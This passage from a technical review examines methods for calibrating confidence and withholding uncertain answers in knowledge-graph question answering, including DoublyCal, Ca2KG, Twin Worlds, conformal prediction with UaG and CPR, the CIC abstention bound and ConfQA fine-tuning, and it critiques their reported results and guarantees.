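| None | 74.7 | 27.7 | 47.7 | 38.8 |
| RoG's paths | 89.3 | 19.6 | 65.3 | 27.4 |
| SubgraphRAG's triples | 88.8 | 11.1 | 61.5 | 39.9 |
| DoublyCal, imitation only | 90.0 | 3.1 | 68.8 | 17.9 |
| DoublyCal, with reinforcement learning | 91.5 | 4.5 | 70.5 | 17.9 |

Retrieving facts does not guarantee better calibration. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG's triples raised hits by 13.8 points but left ECE slightly higher than with no graph.

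The researchers also gave DoublyCal's paths to GPT-3.5-turbo without their scores. For the imitation-only version on WebQSP, removing the scores hardly changed hits and F1 but raised ECE from 3.1 to 21.2. The better answers therefore come from the paths, while the scores improve calibration.

However, confidence in the evidence is a poor substitute for confidence in the answer. When the researchers left out the larger model and returned the entity at the end of each path with that path's confidence, ECE was again 21.2 and F1 fell by 10 points.

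In one example, the question was where Martin Luther King was raised. The small model proposed two paths, his place of birth (Atlanta) and his place of death (Memphis), and gave each a confidence of 0.8. The larger model, GPT-3.5-turbo, gave Atlanta 0.8 but Memphis only 0.1. Without the evidence scores, it gave Memphis 0.2.

The scores can also correct underconfidence. On two-hop questions from MetaQA, a set of questions about films, GPT-3.5-turbo had an F1 of 97.7 and an ECE of 43.7 when it received the paths without scores. Nearly all its answers were right, so an ECE that large must mean its confidence was much too low. A threshold on that confidence could have withheld many right answers. With the scores, ECE fell to 1.2.

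On CWQ, confidence and accuracy still differ by an average of 17.9 points. If this error is mostly overconfidence, answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 would be right only about 72% of the time. *Double-Calibration* acknowledges that a path with one constraint is poorly suited to comparisons and aggregation. This is a likely reason for the gap, since CWQ was built to include such questions.

The researchers repeated the WebQSP test with GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini-2.5-flash, all now well behind the best models. Averaged over these three and GPT-3.5-turbo, DoublyCal raised F1 from 45.8 to 76.5 and lowered ECE from 29.4 to 7.6. The baseline was the same models without a graph, so the averages don't separate the effect of the scores from that of the retrieved facts. Gemini-2.5-flash had the worst calibration without a graph. It gave about 80% of its answers a confidence of 1, but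 only about 60% of those were right.

### Why calibration alone leaves invented answers in place

DoublyCal withheld no answers in these experiments, so users would still have received its wrong ones. *Double-Calibration* does not show how many of these a confidence threshold would catch. It reports a low ECE, which measures calibration, but no AUROC or other measure of how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

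Good calibration makes a threshold easier to choose, because a developer can take the cut-off from the cost rule. For example, a cut-off of 0.75 should work reasonably well on WebQSP, where confidence is close to accuracy. On CWQ, an answer with a stated confidence of 0.85 could pass that cut-off even though its real chance of being right is about 0.67.

*Double-Calibration* includes a case in which the wrong answer still reaches the user. One WebQSP question is where George W. Bush lived as a child, and the only answer marked correct is New Haven. DoublyCal retrieved New Haven with a confidence of 0.8, but the larger model returned "Connecticut" with a confidence of 0.3. A confidence threshold above 0.3 would have withheld this answer, but DoublyCal doesn't use one.

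The example also shows how a faulty list of gold answers can distort a calibration test. Bush was born in New Haven but grew up largely in Midland, Texas, and Freebase lists Midland among the places he lived. RoG and SubgraphRAG both led the model to answer "Midland", with confidences of 0.9 and 1.0. The researchers count these answers as overconfident errors, although the answer is true and the knowledge base supports it.

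### Telling the model that its first answer was wrong

DoublyCal needs training questions with gold answers. *When to Trust* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes Ca2KG, which needs only extra prompts. The first prompt asks for an answer from the retrieved facts. The second tells the model to assume this answer was wrong because the facts were of poor quality, and to select the relevant facts again. The third tells it to assume it used the facts improperly, and to check them again.

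A fourth prompt asks the model to merge answers that mean the same and to give each distinct answer a probability under each of the three prompts. The final score of an answer is

`average probability × (1 − (highest probability − lowest probability))`

The system returns the answer with the highest score. The second factor is meant to penalise answers whose probability changes from prompt to prompt. But the fourth prompt also tells the model to use the same probability under all three, equal to the number of times the answer appeared divided by three. If the model follows this instruction, the second factor is always 1 and the final score can only be 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

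In one example, the question asks who wrote the films that share a director with *Tiresia*. The model answered Luca Fazzi once and then Bertrand Bonello twice. Bonello is correct and scores 0.67. In another example, the model was asked for the capital of Argentina and answered "Argentina" once and "Buenos Aires" twice. It did not follow the counting rule, and gave Buenos Aires probabilities of 0.62, 0.68 and 0.80. Their average is 0.70 and their range is 0.18, so the score is 0.57. In this case, the stability factor measured only how badly the model had followed the rule.

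With GPT-3.5, Ca2KG answered 76.9% of one-hop WebQSP questions correctly, compared with 34.0% for the main baseline. But when Ren and colleagues tested Ca2KG with only its first prompt, it still answered 75.2% correctly, so most of the gain in accuracy does not come from the two added prompts. The table compares the one-prompt and three-prompt versions, using GPT-3.5 for both and giving ECE in percentage points.

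| Test set | Accuracy, one prompt (%) | ECE, one prompt | Accuracy, three prompts (%) | ECE, three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaQA, one hop | 86.5 | 13.4 | 87.6 | 6.7 |
| MetaQA, three hops | 81.7 | 17.2 | 89.6 | 5.5 |
| WebQSP, one hop | 75.2 | 24.5 | 76.9 | 19.6 |
| WebQSP, "three hops" | 79.1 | 21.3 | 81.9 | 10.8 |

(WebQSP questions need at most two hops, so the last label may refer to how far the retriever searched.)

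With one prompt, ECE is close to the error rate in every row, as expected when a system has a single answer and always gives it a confidence of 1. The two added prompts reduce this overconfidence, but not by much on one-hop WebQSP questions. Ca2KG's ECE there is 19.6, while a system with the same 76.9% accuracy that always gave a confidence of 1 would have an ECE of 23.1. All three answers probably agreed on more than half of the questions Ca2KG got wrong.

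Three answers also limit the developer to two thresholds, requiring either two matching answers or all three. Since all three prompts contain the same retrieved facts, rechecking can't recover a missing triple, though it can reveal that the model misread a fact or overlooked a better one. The model may also change a right answer because the prompt says it was wrong, so a changed answer is weaker evidence of an error than it seems.

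Ca2KG withheld no answers, but it replaced some wrong answers with right ones, as with Buenos Aires. The researchers also calculated average accuracy over all possible answer rates, which simulates withholding the least confident answers. On one-hop WebQSP questions, this average was 0.837. Confidence scores unrelated to correctness would give about 0.77, and ranking the answers perfectly would give about 0.97, so Ca2KG's result is about a third of the way between the two. The results for a second model, LLaMA-3, are less reliable, because two baselines have identical figures in three of the four settings, which looks like a copying error.

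### Changing the names in the evidence

*Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an answer comes from the evidence or from the model's memory, and withholds answers that seem to come from memory. The method replaces the names in the question and the evidence with invented ones and checks whether the answer changes to match.

If "Quentin Blake" becomes "Elian Voss" throughout and every book gets an invented title, a model that reads the illustrator triple should return the invented title of *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, which a program can translate back. A model that answered *Matilda* from memory would have no cue for that book in a question about Elian Voss.

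The method makes three copies of each question and its evidence, replacing each name with a different one of the same type, such as one person's name with another's. No two names receive the same replacement. Another language model judges whether the answer to each copy, translated back to the original names, matches the original answer. The system returns the original answer if at least two of the three match, and otherwise abstains.

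Nguyen and colleagues tested this on text passages rather than a knowledge base. In FaithEval, the passages don't contain enough information to answer the questions, so every answer is unsupported. The questions in HotpotQA and MIRAGE are answerable. Each cell gives the abstention rate with an ordinary prompt, followed by the rate with Twin Worlds.

| Model | FaithEval (%) | HotpotQA (%) | MIRAGE (%) |
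|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5.1 → 70.1 | 0.1 → 0.3 | 0.6 → 0.5 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 24.7 → 64.1 | 1.6 → 1.3 | 1.0 → 0.9 |
| Mistral-Small | 28.8 → 65.6 | 1.5 → 1.7 | 2.7 → 2.9 |

GPT-5.1 gave unsupported answers to 94.9% of FaithEval questions with an ordinary prompt and to 29.9% with Twin Worlds, which caused almost no extra abstention on the answerable sets. A method that scores whether the evidence is sufficient abstained about as often as Twin Worlds did on FaithEval (70.7%), but it also abstained on 49.6% of MIRAGE questions.

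The true loss of right answers is probably larger than the table suggests. Human annotators judged whether the evidence was sufficient for 200 questions from HotpotQA and MIRAGE. The Twin Worlds results differed from their judgments on 14% of the questions they considered answerable. In another test, with passages that did support the answer, about 20% of GPT-5.1's answers to renamed copies did not match the original. In some cells of the table, abstention was slightly lower with Twin Worlds, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 93.2% to 93.9%. A rule that only withholds answers can't produce either result, so the two conditions must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the prompt.

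Invented names work better than other changes at preventing the model from answering from memory. When the passages did not support the answer, GPT-5.1's translated answers matched the original 21.5% of the time with invented names, 47.5% with the names of other real entities, and 80.0% when the researchers only reworded the mentions. The model can still answer from memory after rewording because the entity remains recognisable.

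Twin Worlds also caught unsupported answers that repeated sampling missed. On 200 unanswerable questions for which repeated answers agreed and the evidence appeared sufficient, it abstained on 71%, compared with 9% for repeated sampling. Nguyen and colleagues chose these questions because repeated sampling did badly on them, so the gap is exaggerated. Of the other methods, the best one not used to select the questions abstained on 31%.

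A knowledge base should make the renaming easier, because each entity already has a code and a type. The text version relies on a program that finds names, misses some in 4.3% of cases, and doesn't replace the titles of books and films. Invented names also avoid a problem in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, where replacing names with codes hid what kind of thing each entity was.

However, renaming detects reliance on memory but does not detect misreading. A model that treats "designer" as "illustrator" will choose the new title of *The BFG* in every copy, and the wrong answer will pass. A wrong answer will also pass if the retriever fetches facts about the wrong entity and the model answers from them. Renaming also takes four model calls per question instead of one, which raised the average time with GPT-5.1 from 1.6 to 3.8 seconds.

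### Requiring several checks to agree

Since each check misses some errors, Julka combined three. An answer passes if its five samples vary less than is typical for the dataset, the retrieved passages support it at least as much as they contradict it, and the graph contains a short enough path from the question's entities to the answer. Julka applied this rule to saved answers and did not build a system that withholds answers.

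| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 778 | 79 |
| Wrong answers | 339 | 7 |
| Error among answered | 30% | 8% |

Used as a threshold, the rule would withhold 332 wrong answers and 699 right ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 2.1 times as much harm as a right one does good. The answer rate would fall to 7.7%, which is too low for most uses. Julka presents the rule as a way to certify a few answers rather than as a reason to discard the rest. At the same answer rate, a threshold on variation alone would give an error rate of about 19%.

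More than half of the answers that passed were clinical, and 95% of all clinical answers were correct before filtering. Julka had also tuned the graph check on the clinical dataset. On the other five datasets, the error rate was 18% among answers that passed, compared with 37% among all answers.

The evidence and graph checks flagged 134 of the 141 errors that showed no variation across samples. They also flagged about 85% of all answers with low variation, right or wrong, so they are less selective than that count suggests. The graph check is particularly weak outside the clinical dataset. Its AUROC was 0.76 on that dataset but ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 on three sets of multi-hop questions.

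A path from the question to the answer proves only that the two are connected. In one case about the Baltic Cup, a football tournament, a wrong answer passed all three checks because the graph connected it to the question and the retrieved passages seemed to support it. Julka suggests also checking whether the path uses the relation the question asks about. This check would reject *The BFG* when the only link between Blake and the book is "designer".

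## Returning answer sets with a statistical guarantee

A threshold that worked on past questions is not guaranteed to work on future ones. Conformal prediction provides a guarantee for sets of answers. The system returns every candidate that fits the question well enough, and the developer chooses in advance the permitted miss rate, α, which is how often a set may contain no correct answer. Set coverage is the share of questions whose set contains at least one correct answer, so an α of 0.3 requires set coverage of at least 70%.

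### Split conformal prediction

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a nonconformity score, which measures how badly an answer fits a question. It also needs a few hundred calibration questions, which are labelled questions not used to build the system. Any model can supply the score. A better score makes the sets smaller, but the guarantee holds even for a poor one.

The developer records the score of the correct answer to each of the n calibration questions and sorts these scores from best to worst. The cut-off is the k-th smallest, where

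`k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up`

For a new question, the system returns every candidate whose score is at or below the cut-off. With 283 calibration questions and a permitted miss rate of 0.3, k is 284 × 0.7 = 198.8, so the cut-off is the 199th smallest score.

This works because, if the new question is the same kind as the other 283, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 284. The correct answer is in the returned set if that rank is 199 or lower, which has a probability of 199/284, or 70.07%. Ties between scores can only raise this probability.

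Suppose the cut-off is 0.6. For the question of which book Quentin Blake illustrated, the path through "illustrator" scores 0.2, the path through "designer" 0.5 and the path through "writer" 0.7. The system returns *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* and *The BFG* but not *Snuff*. The question counts as covered, although the small knowledge base does not support *The BFG*.

The 70% is an average over the calibration questions the developer might have drawn and over all kinds of question. With 283 calibration questions, the true coverage of the resulting cut-off has a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. Coverage can also differ between kinds of question. According to *Enrich-on-Graph* (2025), 65.5% of WebQSP questions need one hop and the rest need two, so coverage of 80% on the first group and 51% on the second would satisfy a 70% guarantee. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal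 Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites a proof that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the data.

### When the guarantee fails

The argument about ranks requires exchangeability, which means every ordering of the calibration questions and the new question is equally likely. Questions drawn at random from one pool satisfy this condition.

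The guarantee is easy to break in practice. A company might calibrate on questions written by its engineers and then open the system to customers, who ask about other things. It might delete triples after calibration, so the retriever fails more often. Or it might calibrate on the questions it used to train the scoring model, whose scores for those questions will be unusually good. The cut-off is then too strict for new questions, and coverage falls below the target.

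*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested a related method on text passages. The method scores each claim in an answer and removes those below a calibrated threshold. It was fragile when the questions changed and when the prompt contained distracting material. A graph system could have the same problem if its retriever returned more irrelevant triples.

Unanswerable questions cause a different problem, because no set can cover a question that has no correct answer. If a third of all questions are unanswerable, as in GrailQAbility, coverage cannot exceed two thirds. The experiments below avoid this problem by using WebQSP and CWQ, which were meant to contain only answerable questions.

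### Calibrating each stage of the search

*Towards Trustworthy Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies conformal prediction to a search through a knowledge graph. The system, UaG, starts at the topic entity. At each step, it follows a relation if the relation fits the question and the path so far closely enough to pass one cut-off. It adds the entity it has reached to a list of candidates if the whole path fits the question closely enough to pass a second cut-off. Llama-3-8B then reads a separate set of retrieved paths and writes an answer, and UaG keeps only the candidates similar enough to that answer to pass a third cut-off.

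If each of the three stages misses the correct answer for 10% of questions, the whole system may miss it for 10% to 30%, depending on how much those questions overlap. Ni and colleagues therefore treat the three miss rates as settings to tune, and choose among combinations with a method from *Learn then Test* (2021).

Learn Then Test treats each combination as a hypothesis to reject, namely that its true miss rate is above α. The developer runs the complete system on the calibration questions, counts the misses and calculates

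`p = probability that Binomial(n, α) ≤ observed misses`

With 283 questions and an α of 0.3, a system exactly at the limit would miss about 85. If a combination misses only 70, p is about 0.03, so a result this good would be unlikely if the true miss rate were 30% or more. The developer accepts the combination if p is at most δ, the permitted chance of wrongly accepting it. UaG then uses the accepted combination with the smallest sets.

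Testing more combinations makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of combinations. With 100 combinations and a δ of 0.05, a combination could miss at most about 59 questions to pass, instead of 70. With a valid correction, every accepted combination has a miss rate at or below α, with probability at least 1 − δ.

UaG's experiments did not validly correct for multiple testing. According to the appendix to *Towards Trustworthy Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, the Bonferroni correction makes the sets too broad, so the experiments treat the number of tests as one. The published results therefore do not carry the guarantee in the paper's theorem. The proof also does not support the theorem as stated, because the theorem's formula requires every returned entity to be correct, while the proof limits only the chance that none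 of them is.

### The objection to calibrating hop by hop

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conformal Path Reasoning* that hop-by-hop calibration breaks exchangeability. The first-hop cut-off depends on all the calibration questions and determines which entities the search can reach at the second hop. Each second-hop score therefore depends on other questions as well as its own. If a calibration question swapped places with the new question, the cut-off would change, and so would all the later scores.

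They give the example question "Where did the director of Inception study?" If the first hop excludes Christopher Nolan, no later cut-off can recover his university.

The objection rules out simple guarantees for each hop, but it is weaker against Learn Then Test, which tests the miss rate of the complete search. That test remains valid when hops depend on each other, provided the cut-offs are already fixed. However, UaG uses the same calibration questions to set the cut-offs and to test the result. Setting the cut-offs on half of the questions and testing on the other half would fix this weakness and keep the hop-by-hop search.

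### One score per question

Lin and colleagues' own system, CPR, finishes searching before it calibrates. It scores every path it has found, then gives each calibration question the best score among its paths that end at a correct answer. For the Blake question this would be 0.2, the score of the "illustrator" path. Since CPR calculates each question's score without using the other calibration questions, the scores are exchangeable whenever the questions are. CPR then sets the cut-off by the ordinary split conformal rule.

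To find the paths, Qwen3-8B first suggests up to four chains of relations. At each hop, the search extends every active path along its 32 most promising relations and keeps the 32 best paths overall. A small neural network scores each path from text embeddings and three numbers: how well the latest relation matches the question, how well the whole path matches it, and how often that relation led to a correct answer during training. The network learns by comparing correct paths with paths that start the same way but then follow a wrong relation. A path scores higher if its relations resemble those Qwen3-8B suggested.

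A question gets an infinite score if the search finds no correct path for it. The proof in *Conformal Path Reasoning* does not account for how this limits coverage. If 85 or more of the 283 calibration questions have infinite scores, the 199th smallest score is also infinite. The system then returns every path it found, but coverage can still be below 70% because the set cannot include answers that the search missed. Developers should therefore measure how often retrieval finds a correct answer before choosing α. For example, Sawczyn and colleagues used a retriever that found a gold answer too rarely for any calibration to reach 70% coverage on WebQSP or CWQ.

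### Comparing the two systems

Lin and colleagues calibrated CPR on 283 WebQSP questions and 2,764 CWQ questions, and reran UaG with the same language model. The table also includes UaG's original results. Each cell gives set coverage, then the average number of answers per set.

| Test set and permitted miss rate | Required coverage | CPR | UaG, rerun | UaG, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP, 0.3 | 70% | 76.8%, 17.8 | 72.3%, 98.8 | not reported |
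| WebQSP, 0.4 | 60% | 67.3%, 10.1 | 60.4%, 32.5 | 63.1%, 0.9 |
| CWQ, 0.3 | 70% | 76.6%, 24.0 | missed target | not reported |
| CWQ, 0.4 | 60% | 68.1%, 15.3 | missed target | 61.0%, 30.1 |
| CWQ, 0.5 | 50% | 58.8%, 11.4 | missed target | 50.5%, 3.2 |
| CWQ, 0.6 | 40% | 50.2%, 8.4 | 42.1%, 120.2 | 45.2%, 2.6 |

CPR clearly beats the rerun of UaG. At a permitted miss rate of 0.3 on WebQSP, CPR covers more questions with less than a fifth as many answers. On CWQ, the rerun fails to meet its target at permitted miss rates of 0.5 and below.

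It is unsettled whether UaG or CPR is better, because UaG's original results are much better than the rerun and Lin and colleagues do not explain why. With a permitted miss rate of 0.2 on WebQSP, Ni and colleagues reported coverage of 83.1% with 17.9 answers, which is higher than CPR's coverage at almost the same set size. Ni and colleagues used a different language model and calibrated on the whole training set. If they also fine-tuned their text encoder on those questions, their calibration scores would be too favourable. The original UaG still met most of its coverage targets, narrowly missing them at permitted miss rates of 0.45 on WebQSP (52.9% against 55%) and 0.7 on CWQ (29.1% against 30%).

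Lin and colleagues also apply a harsh standard for failure, marking UaG as "Failed" in a test where it covered 19.8% of WebQSP questions against a target of 20%. With 1,628 test questions, chance alone can move measured coverage by a percentage point, so a valid method could easily miss the target by 0.2 points.

CPR has the opposite problem. With a coverage target of 20% on WebQSP, it reached 50.8%. Unless many scores are tied, split conformal prediction should land close to its target, and a 31-point gap is far too large to be chance. Lin and colleagues do not explain this either. The calibration questions may have been harder than the test questions, or the program may differ from the published description. Excess coverage is safe for a user who wants a correct answer somewhere in the set, but it suggests that the guarantee's assumptions did not hold in the experiment.

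The learned scoring network accounts for only part of CPR's advantage over the rerun. When Lin and colleagues replaced it with plain text similarity, WebQSP sets at a miss rate of 0.3 grew from 17.8 to about 22 answers, still far below the rerun's 98.8. The network mattered more on CWQ, where replacing it increased the sets from 24.0 to 33.4 answers and lowered coverage from 76.6% to 72.2%.

In these tests, each question came with a ready-made subgraph of about 1,300 entities on average. Lin and colleagues also merged the WebQSP test subgraphs into one graph of 778,692 entities, which is closer to real use. At an allowed miss rate of 0.3, coverage fell to 70.3%, just above the 70% target, and the average set grew to 27.5 answers. The merged calibration graph had only 244,588 entities, so the calibration and test searches were not fully comparable.

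### How many of the returned answers are wrong

A coverage guarantee does not limit how many wrong answers a set contains. On CWQ, CPR needs sets of about 24 answers to cover 76.6% of questions. *Enrich-on-Graph* reports that 70.6% of CWQ questions have a single gold answer. If questions average about 1.9 gold answers, at most 1.9/24, or 8%, of the returned answers can be correct. Even with an average of three, the maximum would be only 12.5%.

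For 100 questions, CPR would return about 2,400 answers. Coverage means that at least 77 of the questions would have a correct answer in their set, so at least 77 of the returned answers, or 3%, would be correct. At most 190 would be correct, so more than 2,200 would be wrong even though the system had met its guarantee.

Calculating the same ceiling for WebQSP is not useful, because a few of its questions have very long answer lists. In a version of the dataset described in *Answering Ambiguous Questions via Iterative Prompting* (2023), questions have a mean of 22.6 gold answers but a median of 1. For a question with one gold answer, a set of 18 answers contains at least 17 wrong ones.

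Such a set may still help a specialist or a second program that can check each candidate. It is a poor reply to someone who expects a fact, because most of its entities would be invented answers.

A developer might reasonably choose to answer only when the set contains a single entity and abstain otherwise, but the coverage guarantee does not apply to those answers alone. If a fifth of questions had single-entity sets, all of those answers could be wrong and coverage over all questions could still be 70%.

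### Abstaining with a guarantee

Other methods give one answer or abstain, and directly limit the error rate among the answers they give. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (2023) defines the goal as keeping this rate at or below a level chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) presents a simple method of this kind, called CIC. The developer runs the finished model on calibration questions, records an uncertainty score for each answer and marks the answer right or wrong. For each possible threshold, CIC counts how many answers would pass and how many of those are wrong. It then calculates an upper confidence bound, the highest true error rate reasonably consistent with those counts. CIC chooses the threshold that lets through the most answers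 while keeping this bound at or below the permitted error rate α. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the target is unattainable.

CIC can use either of two bounds. With m wrong answers among n accepted, Hoeffding's bound is

`m/n + √( log(1/δ) / 2n )`

The Clopper–Pearson bound has no such simple formula. It is the true error rate at which the probability of m or fewer errors is exactly δ. Suppose 10 of 200 accepted answers are wrong and δ is 0.05. The observed error rate is 5%, Hoeffding's bound is 13.7% and the Clopper–Pearson bound is 8.3%. With a target of 10%, only the Clopper–Pearson bound would allow the threshold.

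Strict targets require many labelled questions. Certifying an error rate of 5% at the same δ requires at least 59 accepted answers with no errors under the Clopper–Pearson bound, and at least 600 under Hoeffding's.

These calculations are valid for one threshold fixed in advance. *I-CALM* warns that bounds calculated one threshold at a time are not valid guarantees after a search over many thresholds. Dong and Shinnou's theorem accounts for the search by dividing δ by the number of thresholds, as the Bonferroni correction does. With 100 thresholds, the minimum of 59 perfect answers rises to 149.

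Their program omits the division. They justify this with fixed-sequence testing, in which a developer tests thresholds in a set order and stops at the first failure. But the published algorithm tests every threshold and keeps the last one that passes, so neither the theorem nor the standard argument for fixed sequences covers it. *COIN* (2025), which uses the same kind of bound, relies on the error rate typically rising as the system accepts less certain answers. The earlier eight-answer example shows that observed error rates do not always rise this way. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) also uses uncorrected thresholds in its main experiments, but compares them with corrected ones and finds that both keep the error below the target.

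CIC assumes exchangeability, like conformal prediction. Its proof actually uses a stronger assumption, that the calibration answers are independent of one another.

### What the abstention guarantee costs

Dong and Shinnou tested CIC with seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using semantic entropy over ten sampled answers as the uncertainty score. The questions came from TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. They randomly split the questions into calibration and test halves 100 times. The table gives average results for a permitted error rate of 10% with the Clopper–Pearson bound. The last two columns are calculated from those averages and rounded to the nearest ten.

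| Model and test set | Error without abstention | Error among answered | Answer rate | Wrong answers withheld per 1,000 questions | Right answers withheld per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, CommonsenseQA | 16.8% | 9.2% | 86.5% | 90 | 50 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 27.1% | 9.0% | 60.8% | 220 | 180 |
| Vicuna-13B, CommonsenseQA | 34.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 340 | 530 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 11.5% | 9.0% | 93.7% | 30 | 30 |
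| Qwen2.5-3B, TriviaQA | 16.3% | 8.6% | 51.7% | 120 | 360 |

The error stayed below 10% in every row, but the trade-off varied widely. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-3B withheld about three right answers for each wrong one, so the threshold is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a right one does good. Vicuna-13B met the target on CommonsenseQA by abstaining on nearly seven questions in eight.

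Tightening the target to 5% cut LLaMA-3.1-8B's answer rate on CommonsenseQA from 60.8% to 39.1%. Per 1,000 questions, this withheld about 40 more wrong answers and 180 more right ones. On TriviaQA, Hoeffding's bound never yielded a threshold for the 5% target for six of the seven models.

The average error exceeded 5% in two cases, reaching 5.7% for Vicuna-7B on TriviaQA and 5.5% for Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA. This does not contradict the theorem, which counts a run that finds no threshold as a success. Only 1 of 100 runs found a threshold for Vicuna-7B, and 14 did for Vicuna-13B. When so few runs find a threshold, the ones they find are more likely to have passed by luck. The share of runs without a threshold is therefore worth reporting alongside the error and answer rates, as *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) does.

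The certified error rate also depends on what counts as correct. On TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou accepted any answer with a sentence similarity of at least 0.6 to the reference. Such a test could accept "New Zealand dollar" when the reference is "Australian dollar". With a knowledge base, comparing entity codes would avoid this mistake, but the gold list would still be missing some correct answers.

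### Applying it to a knowledge base

Dong and Shinnou did not test CIC on a knowledge base. Their models answered without retrieved facts, and they leave retrieval and questions with several answers to future work. The method does not depend on where an answer comes from, so a developer could apply it to a graph system by labelling a few hundred of that system's answers. The whole pipeline, including the knowledge base and the retriever, would have to stay fixed afterwards.

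*Enrich-on-Graph* reports that 48.8% of WebQSP questions have two or more gold answers. If the developer counts each returned entity as a separate answer, the errors are not independent, because one wrong relation can make a whole list wrong, and the bound would be too optimistic. It is safer to treat the complete list as one answer and count it as wrong if any entity in it is wrong, or if the share of wrong entities exceeds a fixed limit.

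Unanswerable questions may require a second threshold. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) separates the chance that a question has an answer from the chance that the model's answer is right, and finds that a score for one does not control errors in the other. When the system used only the answerability score, the upper bound on the wrong-answer rate was 56% and 61% for models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and between 31% and 47% for models with 7 to 14 billion. The paper proposes answering only if both scores pass their thresholds, and certifies this rule with a method from the Learn Then Test family. In a graph system, the answerability threshold would target missing facts and relations, and the confidence threshold would target errors such as reading "designer" as "illustrator".

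## Teaching a model to say it is unsure

With a threshold, a program outside the model decides when to abstain. A developer can instead instruct or train the model itself to decline to answer.

### Instructions to refuse

The easiest method is to add a sentence to the prompt. *Learn to Refuse* (Cao, 2023) tested this on GPT-3.5 with 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Given passages from Wikipedia, the model answered every question and got 53.7% right. With added instructions to refuse difficult questions, it answered 530 and got 55.1% of those right. The instructions therefore removed about 147 right answers and 140 wrong ones. Refusing the same number of questions at random would have removed about 133 wrong answers.

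Cao's full system relied mostly on a threshold. It drew on a small knowledge base of single-fact sentences, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, and refused a question unless at least one retrieved sentence met the condition

`distance from the question / confidence < 0.75`

where the distance is smaller for sentences closer in meaning to the question. The system refused 163 questions, 149 because of this threshold and only 14 because the model judged that it could not answer. Accuracy among answered questions was 65.1%, compared with 46.6% for GPT-3.5 alone. Refusals explain only part of the gain, because the total number of right answers also rose, from about 381 to 426. GPT-3.5 had also written the knowledge base itself, so support from that base did not make an answer true.

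The same instruction can affect models very differently. *ConfQA* (2025), a paper from Meta, tested the instruction "Answer only if you are confident" on questions about single facts in DBpedia. With Llama-3.1-70B, right answers fell from 52.0% to 47.0% of questions, while wrong answers stayed at about 26%. The instruction cut Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers from 52.8% to 23.5% and its right ones from 21.3% to 12.0%. It had almost no effect on Gemma-3-4B's wrong answers, which went from 76.0% to 75.2%. Results also varied by test set. On CRAG, the instruction lowered Llama's wrong answers from 25.7% to 20.2% and its right ones by only 1.2 points.

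Adding examples to the prompt is just as unpredictable. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) gave three sizes of Qwen2.5 five worked examples, one of which was a refusal. The examples raised the share of unanswerable questions refused from 9.4% to 59.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 56.9% to 66.2% for the 32-billion model, but lowered it from 47.2% to 45.9% for the 7-billion model. Developers therefore have to test a refusal prompt on the exact model they will use.

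### Training on the model's own mistakes

Training can make a model respond to such an instruction more reliably. The Meta researchers produced their model, ConfQA, in five steps:

1. A program turns DBpedia facts into 3,000 questions, each about one attribute of one entity. A third concern famous entities, a third moderately popular ones and a third obscure ones.
2. Llama-3.1-70B answers each question from memory, with the instruction to answer only if confident.
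3. A larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, compares each answer with the DBpedia fact.
4. If the answer is right, the DBpedia answer becomes the training label. If it is wrong, the label is "I am unsure about the answer".
5. The researchers fine-tune Llama-3.1-70B on these labels, with the instruction still in the prompt.

Suppose the model correctly names Quentin Blake as the illustrator of *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* but names the wrong illustrator for an obscure book. The model then learns to give Blake's name for the first question and to say it is unsure for the second, even though the program has the right name for both.

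The researchers left out the right name deliberately. When they used the DBpedia answer as the label for every question, the model abstained on only 2.8% of the DBpedia test questions and got 49.2% wrong. It had apparently learned to answer whether or not it knew the answer. The instruction also has to be present during training. When it appeared only in the test prompt, wrong answers in the DBpedia test rose from 5.2% to 13.8%.

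The knowledge base supplies only the training questions. The finished model answers from memory, without retrieved facts, so "wrong" in the results below means false, not unsupported by a knowledge base.

### What ConfQA removed and what it cost

The table compares the original Llama-3.1-70B without the instruction to ConfQA with it. SimpleQA contains difficult questions about minor details. The first three result columns are shares of all questions, and the last is calculated from them.

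| Test set | Right (%) | Withheld (%) | Wrong (%) | Error among answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 52.0 → 31.5 | 22.0 → 63.3 | 26.0 → 5.2 | 33 → 14 |
| IMDb | 44.8 → 32.5 | 34.2 → 63.3 | 21.0 → 4.2 | 32 → 11 |
| SimpleQA | 20.0 → 4.9 | 44.1 → 93.1 | 35.9 → 2.1 | 64 → 30 |
| CRAG | 58.7 → 39.4 | 15.6 → 56.2 | 25.7 → 4.4 | 30 → 10 |

The researchers summarise these results as a hallucination rate below 5%. That rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly, so a model can lower it by answering fewer questions. On SimpleQA, ConfQA answered only 7% of the questions and got three in ten of those wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of 2.1%.

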